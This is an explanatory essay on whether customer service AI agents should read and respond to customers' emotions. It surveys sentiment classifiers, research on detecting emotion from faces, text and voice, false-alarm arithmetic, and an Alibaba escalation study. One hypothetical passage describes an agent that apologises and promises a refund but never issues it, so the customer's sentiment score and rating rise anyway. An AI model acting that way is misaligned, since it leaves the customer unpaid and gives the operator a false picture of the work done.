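# Should customer-facing AI agents read and respond to user emotions?

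## What it means for a service agent to read and respond to emotion

A customer-facing AI agent is software that talks to a company's customers and can act on their requests, such as by looking up an order, moving a booking or issuing a refund. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The company that deploys the agent, called its operator, writes its instructions, supplies facts about products and policies, and connects it to "tools", which are functions in the company's systems that the model can call. Anthropic's developer guide *Customer support agent* uses the example of a car insurer's chat assistant, which asks for the car's make and mileage and the driver's age, sends them to a pricing tool, and tells the customer the price it returns. When the agent cannot or should not settle a matter, it hands the conversation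 to a human worker, which is called escalation.

Older chatbots mostly retrieved answers to common questions, and customers now expect more. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task for them. Half of the customers found service easier when companies use generative AI, and 87% thought it essential that these companies also let customers reach a person. In *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, Gibson (2026) reports from the same survey that only 7% of customers had used a company chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact, and that 27% would try one again after a bad experience.

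Emotion matters in customer service because people mostly contact a company when something has gone wrong. *Customer Sentiment in Web-Based Service Interactions* (Yom-Tov, Ashtar and colleagues, 2018) analysed 390,438 chats between customers and human staff at a telecommunications company. On average, the customers' wording started negative and ended positive. A good human worker notices the negative start and adjusts, and many companies now want their software to do the same.

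Suppose a phone company charges a customer twice for March. She explains the problem in a chat on Monday and again by email on Wednesday. On Friday she writes in the chat, "You charged me twice in March. This is the third time I have explained it. Please refund the second payment."

### Two ways of taking in emotion

A language model produces each reply from the whole text of the conversation so far, so it processes the wording of a complaint even if nobody designed it to detect feelings. The phrase "the third time" is part of the input, along with "March" and "refund", and can change the tone, length and content of the answer. The operator can instruct the model to disregard tone, but removing tone from the input would require rewriting the customer's message. The system may respond to tone without ever outputting the word "frustrated" or keeping any record of the customer's mood apart from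 the transcript.

The other way is to use a separate classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. It gives a message or conversation a sentiment score, which is a number or label ranging from negative to positive. *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage* describes a typical classifier from Zendesk, which makes customer service software. It gives each new request one of five values, from "Very Negative" to "Very Positive", and a second field shows how likely the label is to be correct. The classifier bases the first score on the subject line and opening message, and operators can choose to have it update the score after each reply.

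Vendors measure sentiment on different scales. Klaviyo's *Use Customer sentiment analysis to route and prioritize support in Helpdesk* describes a score from 0 to 10 plus a label such as "Urgent" or "Promoter". Genesys' *Understand sentiment analysis* describes a score from −100 to +100 that gives more weight to the end of the conversation, on the reasoning that the customer's final mood matters most.

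The two routes can use the same technology, since Klaviyo's scorer is itself a language model, but they differ in what remains afterwards. A classifier leaves a value that other systems can store, search and act on. *Search conversations analyzed by Contact Lens*, from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), describes software that lets a manager find every conversation that scored −1 or lower on a scale from −5 to +5, and restrict the search to the time a customer spent with a bot or in a queue. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now lets you enable or disable sentiment analysis* (2025) reports that since March 2025 operators have been able to switch off the scoring and keep the transcripts and summaries, whereas there is no such switch for a language model's exposure to the customer's wording.

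Speech adds a complication because much of the feeling in a phone call is in the voice. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes three designs for developers. In a chained pipeline, one program turns speech into text, a language model works on the text, and another program speaks the reply. If a customer says "fine" through gritted teeth, the language model receives only the word "fine". *External Voice Solutions Accelerator*, a slide deck on OpenAI's voice models, lists the loss of accent and tone as a drawback of transcription. In the second design, a single model works on the audio directly, so pitch and pace are part of its input, just as wording is in a chat.

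In the third design, one model holds the spoken conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate system. At least in principle, this could let a caller's tone affect how the agent speaks without affecting what the company decides.

Some vendors have made sensitivity to tone an explicit feature. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes an "affective dialog" setting that makes a model from the older Gemini 2.5 generation try to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. Other vendors score calls without using the voice. Zendesk's classifier, for example, works on the transcript after the call has ended.

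### Felt, expressed and inferred emotion

What a customer feels, what her words convey and what a system infers can all differ. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) separates three tasks that researchers tend to group under one name: inferring what a speaker feels, what a listener would think the speaker feels, and what the speaker is trying to convey. Claims about the first are common in the scientific literature and, in Mohammad's view, the most often misused. Mohammad holds that no machine can infer a person's true emotional state, though one may detect a useful part of it. Many systems measure only how emotional the language is, whatever their stated goal.

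Felt emotion is what the customer feels. Expressed emotion is the feeling her words or voice convey to others. Emotion inference is the system's judgement about what she feels, based only on that expression and perhaps some of her behaviour. Zendesk defines its sentiment field as the user's feeling at the moment of contact, but a subject line and one message are not enough to determine that.

A furious customer may write a courteous email, and another may exaggerate her anger because, as Yom-Tov and colleagues point out, some customers believe that it gets them better results. In a pilot sample for the same study, human readers found no emotion in about 70% of messages. The caller may also be an AI. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) covers an AI service that phones businesses and negotiates bills for its subscribers. If Grok Bot sounds impatient,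 a classifier can score the impatience, but the score is poor evidence of what the subscriber feels.

"Negative" also covers several conditions that call for different treatment. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) defines frustration, following the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, as the emotional state that results when an obstacle keeps someone from satisfying a need. The paper studied an appointment-booking agent in daily use, whose users tended to show frustration through context and repetition more than through emotional words. One user could come only after six in the evening because of work, but the system offered the next free slot anyway. The remedy for frustration is fairly clear, which is to remove the obstacle.

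An angry customer blames someone, and may want the company to admit fault as well as pay. A distressed customer is having trouble coping, perhaps because the second payment emptied her account two days before the rent was due. A blunt customer may not be expressing emotion. In the booking conversations that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues collected, the average user turn was about three tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so curt replies were normal. Customers who answered "no" several times were often just turning down time slots, but detection software tended to classify these answers as frustration.

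The Friday message fits all four descriptions. It contains no insult, exclamation mark or emotion word. But the double payment is in the company's accounts and the two earlier contacts are in its records, so an agent can work out much of what she needs without forming a view about how she feels.

### What an agent can do about it

Reading emotion and responding to it are separate capabilities. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 298 studies, treats understanding emotion and expressing it as different fields of work, each with its own methods and failures. In customer service, responses include much more than expressing emotion. They range from no response to a permanent record, and a mistaken reading generally does more harm toward the permanent-record end of that range.

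1. Do nothing about the emotion. The agent finds the second payment and refunds it, in the words it would use with a cheerful customer. The complaint still gets an answer; her mood makes no difference to it.

2. Simplify or speed up the service. The agent opens Monday's chat and Wednesday's email, spares her a fourth explanation and goes straight to the refund. The version in Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* is a shorter deadline for the first reply when a message scores "Very Negative".

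3. Offer a human. The agent gives her the choice between a refund now and a conversation with someone in billing. Zendesk's guide also has operators send negative messages to a senior worker or alert a manager. Some customers will soon have a route to a person that runs on a clock instead of a score: under a California law described in PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a call back. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

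4. Express empathy. "I'm so sorry. Explaining this three times must have been exhausting." Expressed empathy means words or tone that present the speaker as understanding or sharing the customer's feelings. It moves no money, but it guesses aloud at her state of mind, and it implies something about the speaker too. Zendesk's guide includes an automatic version, an "empathetic auto-reply" that negative sentiment sets off.

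5. Change the offer or the decision. The agent adds a $20 credit that a calmer customer with the same double charge would not get, or skips a check that normally precedes a refund.

6. Record the score. A "Negative" label goes onto her file and into a weekly report. It may also count towards the record of the worker who took over the chat, since the console in Google Cloud's *Sentiment analysis* displays a sentiment score for each one. She will probably never see the label, and it outlasts the conversation.

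An operator can combine these responses and use a single number to choose among them. AWS's *Providing great customer experiences using real-time sentiment analysis with Amazon Connect* walks developers through a demonstration for an invented car rental company. A classifier labels the customer's message and gives its confidence in that label as a number between 0 and 1. The demonstration uses that confidence score to measure how upset the customer is. A customer whose message scores above 0.70 goes to a human worker, and one whose message scores below it gets a 25% discount on the next rental.

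A classifier's confidence in its label doesn't measure how intense the emotion is. It can be nearly certain that a mild grumble is negative and quite unsure about sarcastic rage. In the scripts, both customers begin by asking for a human, but only the one who was overcharged gets one, while the one who complains of long lines at the counter gets the discount. AWS also describes a positive mood as an opportunity to sell the customer something extra. This is a teaching example, not evidence of what any real company does, but it shows how easily a company could use a sentiment label to set a price.

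### How operators measure the result

The most familiar measure is the satisfaction rating, the score a customer gives the service afterwards. The telecommunications company in the study by Yom-Tov and colleagues asked customers to rate their satisfaction from 1 ("Very unsatisfied") to 5 ("Very Satisfied") and to say, yes or no, whether the interaction had resolved their need. Both measures cover only customers who receive the survey and answer it.

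A sentiment score can be computed from a customer's messages, without a survey. The tool that Yom-Tov and colleagues built added up points for words and punctuation. "Pleased" counted +1, "very pleased" +2, "not pleased" −1, and "hello???" −2. The tool classified a message as positive if its total was above zero. Products such as Klaviyo's now use a language model for the scoring, but the result is still a number that represents a mood. Operators can compare the scores at the start and end of a conversation, or average them over the whole conversation.

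Repeat contact is when a customer comes back with the same problem, a sign that the first attempt did not solve it. The operator can count repeat contacts from its own records, over a period it chooses, without a questionnaire or a guess about feelings. However, someone has to recognise when two contacts are about the same problem, such as a chat on Friday and another on Monday about the same payment, and the count misses customers who give up.

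These measures are related but far from interchangeable. Yom-Tov and colleagues found that sentiment scores across a chat accounted for about 29% of the variation in satisfaction ratings. They suggest that automatic scoring could replace surveys, which seems optimistic when more than two-thirds of the variation is unexplained.

Suppose the agent apologises warmly to the double-charged customer and promises a refund, but never calls the refund tool. She writes "thank you", her sentiment score rises, and she rates the chat four out of five. A week later the money still hasn't arrived, and she contacts support again. Of these measures, only repeat contact shows the failure. Anthropic's guide advises operators to aim for sentiment that holds steady or improves in 90% of conversations, a satisfaction rating of at least 4 out of 5, and 70 to 80% of inquiries handled without a human. Its list of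 business measures does not include repeat contact.

### Which readings, which responses, whose interest

An agent built on a language model processes the wording of a complaint whatever its operator prefers, so operators can't really just allow or forbid reading emotion. They can decide which readings may justify which responses, and whose interests those responses should serve. That a customer has explained her problem before is a modest claim that records can confirm, and it is enough to justify not asking her to explain again. That she is distressed is a much larger claim, and using it to justify a credit, a refusal or a lasting label requires much stronger evidence.

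The question has to include whose interests the agent serves, because the same reading of a customer's emotion can be used for or against her. The agent can respond to a low sentiment score by transferring her to someone with the authority to fix her bill, or by offering a discount that keeps her from reaching that person. Other customers are affected too. If the agent ranks complaints by how upset they sound, a man with an identical double charge who wrote a polite first message waits longer for his money.

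## How well software can tell what a customer feels

When a vendor says its emotion classifier is 90% accurate, it means that the classifier's labels matched a set of reference labels 90% of the time. How much that figure is worth depends on where the reference labels came from. Developers have three main sources. They can hire actors to perform anger or joy and count the performed emotion as the right answer, pay outside annotators to read or listen to conversations and label the emotion they perceive, or ask the speakers what they felt.

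These sources could easily give different answers about the phone company's double-charged customer. An actor playing her would probably raise her voice. An annotator who reads "This is the third time I have explained it" might choose annoyance. The customer herself might say that she was mostly worried about the rent. A classifier that matched one of these answers would be wrong according to the other two.

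*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) measured the gap between annotators' and speakers' judgments of emotion in customer service. It used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which participants believe they are talking to a machine but a hidden person writes the replies. The 179 participants played customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms companies, and produced 2,148 written conversations. The operators had instructions to steer each conversation toward a good, neutral or bad ending, and could use irony, misunderstandings and unhelpful answers to do so.

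Participants labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same conversations. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between an annotator and the participant averaged only 0.21. Participants often reported fear or relief where the annotators had marked neither. More than half of the gratitude labels came from the annotators alone, probably because "thank you" is an obvious cue that people also type out of habit. Annoyance matters more to a complaints department, but the annotators' agreement with one another on it was only 0.32, compared with 0.96 for gratitude.

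The participants were playing a role and labelled their feelings afterwards, so some of the gap may come from faulty memory or half-hearted acting. But a better model alone won't close it, because a classifier trained on annotators' labels gets better at matching those labels, and they matched the participants' own reports poorly.

A speaker's own report is not a final authority on what they feel. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out that people can have an emotion without noticing it, and that some people cannot put their emotions into words. Physical measurements don't settle the question either. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same. Because every measure of emotion depends on human judgement at some point, Barrett and colleagues advise readers of this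 research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

### The argument about faces

Most of the scientific debate over inferring emotions concerns faces. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that six emotions can each be read from a facial expression, such as anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and rarely when they aren't (specificity), and both patterns must hold across people, situations and cultures (generalizability). The EU's AI Act later listed shortcomings in these three areas among its reasons for concern about emotion recognition.

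The review uses a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants to assess how reliably the expected facial movements accompany an emotion. The correlation between those movements and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. A program that measured every facial muscle perfectly but relied on the expected expression would therefore miss nearly four in five episodes.

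Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies don't report how often the expected expression appears without the emotion. A company would need this figure to estimate its false alarms. Individual failures are easy to find, though. People scowl when they are concentrating or confused, as well as when they are angry. *Context Reconsidered*, an article by Barrett, shows a close-up of a woman's face. Her emotion seems obvious until the full photograph shows that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

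Barrett and colleagues argue that the link between facial expressions and emotions looked stronger than it is because of how many classic experiments were designed. Participants saw a posed face and picked an emotion from a short list. Someone who sees a scowl and can choose only among happiness, fear, surprise, anger, sadness and disgust will pick anger. When experimenters supplied stories about other states, people described the same scowls as "determined" or "puzzled". Agreement also dropped sharply when people had to use their own words.

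*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of professional actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. The actors used varied faces for the same emotion, and only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) were expressed with even moderate reliability and specificity. So a classifier that does well on stock performances of anger may have learned a convention that good actors don't follow.

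The software also makes errors when it measures the face. In laboratory images, programs that code facial movements agree with human experts more than 90% of the time. In a 2017 contest that used everyday images, agreement was below 83%. Better cameras and models can fix these errors, and presumably have reduced them since, but they don't solve the problem of inferring "she is angry" from "her brow lowered". Barrett and colleagues conclude that such products detect facial movements, not emotions.

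### What the other side replies

*Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue, replies that the debate has focused on too few emotions and too few stock faces. If people have many more than six kinds of feeling, a poor match between six words and six expressions is weak evidence about how much a face can reveal. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later statement of this position, describes more than 20 kinds of emotion that blend into one another. It rejects the constructivist view that people build emotions such as anger from simpler feelings and learned concepts. Barrett and colleagues had already considered longer lists of emotions, and argued that studies of the additional emotions mostly share the flaws of earlier studies.

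The best evidence that facial expressions track feelings comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with each person's report of what they felt. When averaged over many viewers, facial reactions to a video were a good predictor of the average feelings reported, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of experience, a much richer link than older studies found.

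However, prediction was only modest for one person at a time. A single American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression, and a single Japanese participant's captured 3.1%. The experimenters had also told everyone to use their faces expressively, which customers have no reason to do. Cowen worked at the time for Hume AI, which sold emotion-measuring software.

The dispute matters less for customer service than it first appears, because both camps' data show that a single expression is weak evidence of what one person feels. A film studio that shows a trailer to 500 people can learn a good deal by averaging their expressions, and Barrett and colleagues don't deny that faces carry information. But an agent that handles complaints has to judge one customer at a time.

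Barrett and colleagues think combining many weak cues might work better, especially if the system learns how a particular person behaves in different situations. A service agent has some of the context they ask for, such as the case history, but it rarely has a record of how the customer normally writes or talks.

### From faces to written complaints

The 22% figure is about faces and shouldn't be used for chat, but the questions behind it apply there too. Do frustrated customers usually write in a recognisable way, do calm customers also write that way, and does the pattern hold for different kinds of people? Text has the big advantage that a customer can simply type "I am furious", and the disadvantage that so much of its wording is convention.

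Labat and colleagues trained small language models on their conversations and tested how well the models could detect the emotion in a customer's latest turn. The models were right about 74% of the time, but half of the turns were neutral. They were nearly useless for catching annoyed customers, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. The F1 score combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was about 0.90 for gratitude, 0.86 for neutral messages, 0.4 for anger and between 0.11 and 0.15 for annoyance.

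An operator might also want to know how a customer will react before the agent sends a reply. Using only the earlier messages, the best trained model predicted the next emotion correctly about 55% of the time, barely more often than a program that always answers "neutral". GPT-5 nano, a small general-purpose model with no training on the conversations, was correct between 16% and 21% of the time and predicted negative emotions far too often.

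Larger models are better at recognising emotion that people have already put into words. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) used 2,025 role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller over whether the buyer had been sent the wrong item. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the emotions in each message, using the earlier dialogue as context. Its anger ratings, averaged over each dispute, correlated at 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported. The correlation was 0.29 for an older model trained on Twitter posts, which labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy.

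The improvement is real, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the participants rated how much frustration each side had expressed, and the researchers averaged the ratings across the pair. The result shows that a language model can tell a heated dispute from a calm one, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can tell what one buyer felt when he typed one line. A correlation of 0.54 also leaves about 70% of the variation in reported frustration unexplained.

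A customer who answers "no" gives software far less evidence of emotion than the buyers and sellers did, because they wrote in sentences and their scenario gave them plenty to argue about.

### Short answers on real calls

*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, November 2026) examined an automated caller that phones eye patients for routine follow-up. Most of its authors work at Ufonia, the London company whose calls they studied. Across more than 2,000 calls, about 59% of the patients' turns (what one person says before the other replies) were one or two words long. The share is 13% in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues that is a standard test for emotion recognition.

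The automated caller transcribes a patient's answer before passing it to the language model, so the model receives only text. In two of the calls, patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time". Human annotators who listened to the calls labelled one answer frustrated and the other not, but the two transcribed answers are identical.

The researchers gave 714 turns from 30 calls to five models that accept either text or audio. Annotators had labelled 39 of the one-word turns as frustrated. From the transcripts, each model flagged three or four of these, including three that every model flagged. The output doesn't reveal the misses, because a system that has to choose between "frustrated" and "not frustrated" treats a lack of evidence as calm. A program that used only the number of words in a turn scored 57% on balanced accuracy (the average of the share of frustrated turns it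 caught and the share of calm turns it correctly left unflagged), compared with 50% for guessing.

The annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation while the models judged each turn alone, which may have put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers checked this on the six calls they had studied most closely by giving three models the question that the patient was answering. The models went from flagging two of 21 frustrated one-word turns to flagging between three and five, so context helped a little but didn't substitute for hearing the voice. The annotators agreed with one another about as often on one-word turns as on long ones, so the short answers weren't especially ambiguous to people who could hear them.

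Whether giving a model the audio helps depends on the model and the instructions. When the prompt told them to attend to delivery, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an average of three percentage points higher with audio than with the transcript, but the margin of error includes no gain. Audio did make their calm labels more reliable. Of the turns that both models consistently labelled calm, 13.0% were actually frustrated when the models used the transcript, compared with 6.9% when they used audio. The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers used the same prompt for text and audio. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and two small open models did worse with audio than with text under the prompt about delivery.

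Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized frustration in the most short answers, 23 of the 39, but it also wrongly flagged 77 other one-word turns as frustrated. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the clinical calls. It matched the best model overall but missed all 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls they had added to the original six.

Michael and colleagues warn against treating their rates as those of a deployed system. They used low satisfaction scores and complaints about talking to a machine to find calls likely to contain frustration, and in the first six calls they included equal numbers of frustrated and calm turns. The 13.0% therefore overstates how often a "calm" label would be wrong in ordinary use. The comparison between short and long turns is more reliable, because the same failure appeared in the short turns of the acted dialogues. All these results measure agreement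 with listeners, since nobody asked the patients what they felt.

### When only the voice carries the frustration

Real calls make it hard to study the effects of words and tone separately, because a frustrated caller usually changes both. Luo, Lu and Salam separated the two in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (November 2026). They took 353 questions on subjects such as science and mathematics and made four recordings of each: neutral words in a neutral tone, neutral words in a frustrated tone, frustrated words in a neutral tone, and frustrated words in a frustrated tone. This 2x2 design lets researchers change the tone while keeping the words fixed, or the reverse. A speech synthesiser produced all 1,412 clips, with one voice per question.

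Eight voice-native models, which take in sound directly instead of a transcript, were told to ignore the words and label the tone of voice as neutral or frustrated. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, the models answered "frustrated" for 40% to 75% of clips, which in a sense matched the speaker's apparent mood but not the voice. The models were judging the words despite the instruction.

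The frustrated voices were subtle. Ten human listeners judged shorter excerpts from 50 of the questions and were right 65.3% of the time, well above chance. They labelled 56% of the frustrated voices as frustrated, and 25% of the neutral ones. The models scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts, which is what guessing would give. Seven of the eight models detected acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips. An excellent result in a vendor's demonstration with a shouting actor is therefore very weak evidence that the product can detect frustration in a tired customer on her third call.

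Some information about tone does reach the models. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of the two models whose internals could be inspected. Using signals from the part of each model that processes sound, the classifiers picked the frustrated clip out of a pair 67% and 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. At the point where the models produce their answers, accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%, and the second figure is no better than chance. When the words also expressed frustration, a stronger tone made several models more likely to report it. Better training might therefore recover much of the information about tone that the models now lose.

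Frustrated tone also made no detectable difference to how accurately seven of the eight models answered the questions. These models had mostly failed to recognize that callers were upset, so the result doesn't show that they would treat upset and calm callers alike if they could tell them apart. Later models that recognize frustration could answer differently.

The voices in this test were synthetic and asked exam questions in English, and a person arguing about a bill may be easier to read. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, which appear in both papers, also did poorly with real patients in the clinical study. For now, an operator that replaces a chained pipeline with a voice-native model shouldn't assume that the new model can detect frustration. The operator would have to test this on its own calls and test again with every new version, since Gemini 3.8 Flash caught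 four of the frustrated one-word answers, while the older 2.5 Pro caught 23.

### Whose feelings the software gets wrong

Errors are more serious when they vary with a customer's culture, accent or disability than when they fall evenly on everyone, because some groups then get worse service. The evidence on such differences is patchy.

The evidence that people interpret facial expressions differently is strongest for differences between cultures. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. As Barrett and colleagues recount, Hadza participants matched faces to stories better than chance only when they could distinguish the options by whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a wide-eyed, gasping face as threatening, whereas Westerners see it as afraid.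 So a crude positive-or-negative score may work better across cultures than a label such as "angry".

Cowen and colleagues found that similar facial movements went with similar feelings in Japan, North America and Europe, but that many movements differed in intensity in Japan. A system that raises an alarm when an expression reaches a certain intensity could therefore misjudge Japanese customers if that threshold was set using American faces, even if the system had learned which movements go with which feelings. The Japanese sample included only 61 people.

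These studies offer warnings about race, accent, dialect and disability but few measurements. Rakshit and colleagues caution that automated systems may label certain groups "angry" and treat them unfairly. They saw little sign in their own data of the interaction between gender and culture that systematic mislabelling might produce, but they left the question to future work. Luo and colleagues used preset English voices, and Michael and colleagues used one service in one language. Neither study tested how detectors handle a strong regional accent, a stammer or the flat speech that can follow a stroke, so an operator can't assume from them that detectors work well for customers who speak in these ways.

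The models showed one clear bias in the clinical calls. Their predictions correlated more strongly with the length of a turn than the annotators' labels did, so they tended to miss frustration in people who said little. Some people speak briefly by temperament, and others because they are ill, hard of hearing or using a second language. If those customers are just as frustrated as talkative ones, a transcript-based system will notice their frustration less often. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't compare such groups, but an operator could easily check it by comparing error rates for short and long messages.

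### How many alerts are right

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the emotion it looks for is uncommon. Say 100 of 1,000 chats involve a frustrated customer, and the detector flags 70% of those chats (its recall) and correctly leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 70 chats with frustrated customers and 135 without, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

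| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frustrated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not frustrated | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 205 alerts, of which 70 (34%) are right. It wrongly flags only 15% of the customers who aren't frustrated, but there are 900 of them, so it raises 135 false alarms. That is nearly twice the number of correct alerts, which come from flagging 70% of the 100 frustrated customers. If half as many customers were frustrated, only about one alert in five would be right. If the operator could raise specificity to 95% without losing recall, false alarms would drop to 45 and the share of correct alerts would rise to 61%.

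The assumed detector is rather good, with a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. The best that Michael and colleagues measured across their 30 calls was about 72%. On audio of one-word turns, only 23 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100 alerts were correct, even though the sample had more frustration than ordinary calls would have.

A detector's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If a calm customer sends ten messages, and each has an independent 15% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. Errors on messages from the same person aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that quotes its accuracy per message and acts once per conversation will still raise more false alarms than it expects.

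Whether one correct alert in three is good enough depends on what the agent does with an alert. Suppose each alert makes it add the line "Would you like to talk to a person?" It would make 70 useful offers and 135 unnecessary ones, so the policy is worth having if a useful offer does more than about twice as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. It probably does, because a calm customer can ignore the line. A few will accept and take up a worker's time, but some of those will have a good reason. The 30 frustrated customers whom the detector missed are no worse off than before, provided that anyone can ask for a person without an offer.

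Now suppose each alert triggers a $20 credit. The company pays out $4,100, including $2,700 to customers who weren't frustrated, and 30 frustrated customers get nothing. Two people with the same double charge receive different amounts because of a guess that is usually wrong, and neither can correct it by clicking "no thanks". If the alert instead leads to an extra fraud check or a refusal, 135 customers face one even though they were calm. Greater accuracy would reduce these mistakes, but the company would still be deciding what it owes based on mood, when it could check its own payment records to see whether it charged the customer twice.

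## Using signs of frustration to change the service or bring in a person

The best case for reading emotion treats frustration as a fault report. A customer who gets annoyed with an agent has usually run into something the agent did wrong or couldn't do, and the annoyance may be the first evidence of it that reaches the company. If the system notices in time, the agent can change course or fetch a person. The argument has five premises:

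1. Frustration usually means that the service is failing this customer.
2. It reveals the failure early, or reveals failures that the company's other data miss.
3. Software can detect it well enough to act on.
4. Acting on it, by changing the service or handing over, improves the result.
5. The company couldn't get the same improvement by simpler means, such as a button that reaches a person.

The first premise is nearly true by definition because frustration is a response to an obstacle, though the obstacle may be a policy the company applied correctly. The third depends on how many errors are acceptable for a given response, and many are acceptable when the response is an offer of help. The other three need evidence about what happens to customers, and the best available comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

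### The experiment at Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, and 680,676 of their chats from August 2024. For the first two weeks, everyone worked without an AI agent. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that handled some of their chats, while the other 345 still handled every chat themselves.

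The agent handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Each of these chats had a human supervisor who could take over at any time but typically had about three chats open at once, so Alibaba added two monitoring programs. An intention monitor checked for requests that had moved beyond the problems the agent handled. A sentiment monitor checked the customer's wording throughout the chat for signs of frustration and other negative emotions, such as doubts about who or what was answering. An alert from either monitor transferred the chat to the supervisor, who had to finish it.

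On the standardised problems, giving workers the agent shortened chats by 16.8% and lowered ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contact within seven days did not clearly change in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points in a version that compared hours instead of days.

The researchers then sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they had escalated and compared each with a similar chat that a person had handled from start to finish.

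| Type of escalation | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical (intention monitor) | 4,879 | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional (sentiment monitor) | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| None | 3,874 | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.858 |

The durations are rough because they are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of chat length, and these approximate percentage changes only when the changes are small. With an exact conversion, chats with an emotional escalation ran about 50% longer than their human-handled matches, and chats with no escalation ran about 48% shorter.

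On these figures, bringing in a person worked well when the agent couldn't handle a request but badly when the customer had become frustrated, which is the case that matters most to the argument for reading emotion.

### Late alerts and weaker rescues

Wang and colleagues blame the timing. Technical escalations and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier in a chat than emotional escalations, which tended to come late, after negative feeling had built up. By then, they suggest, workers saw the chat as beyond saving and put in less effort. They link this to "learned helplessness", the theory that people stop trying when their efforts seem to make no difference.

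Workers gave customers less help with the problem after an emotional escalation than after a technical one. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after emotional escalations and 10.0 after technical ones. A language model that scored the transcripts rated 44% of workers' interventions as proactive after emotional escalations, compared with 58% after technical ones. It also gave them lower scores for seeking information and offering solutions, but about the same scores for empathy.

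The paper's averages imply that emotional escalations did come late, after roughly seven rounds of messages, compared with about three for technical ones. Some of this delay is inherent in the method, because people need time to become frustrated and then to show it. A detector that relies on frustrated wording will tend to find a failure after the customer has been dealing with it for a while, which weakens the second premise.

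The evidence about effort is weaker. The difference in messages is about one per chat. Wang and colleagues also count the worker's smaller share of the conversation (43% of rounds, against 65% after technical escalations) as a sign of disengagement, but that share would fall anyway if the agent kept the chat longer. Workers may have asked fewer questions because the customer had already answered them, or offered fewer solutions because none existed. The study includes no interviews or surveys asking workers whether they had given up.

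Pay may have mattered too. On ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus for quality. On chats that the agent could take, it paid by volume, which gave supervisors little financial reason to spend extra time helping an angry customer. This could explain why effort dropped so easily when a chat became unpleasant, but not why emotional escalations went worse than technical ones, since both paid the same.

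### What the random assignment can and can't settle

Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, but not which chats escalated or why, so the comparison between types of escalation is much less reliable than the overall result.

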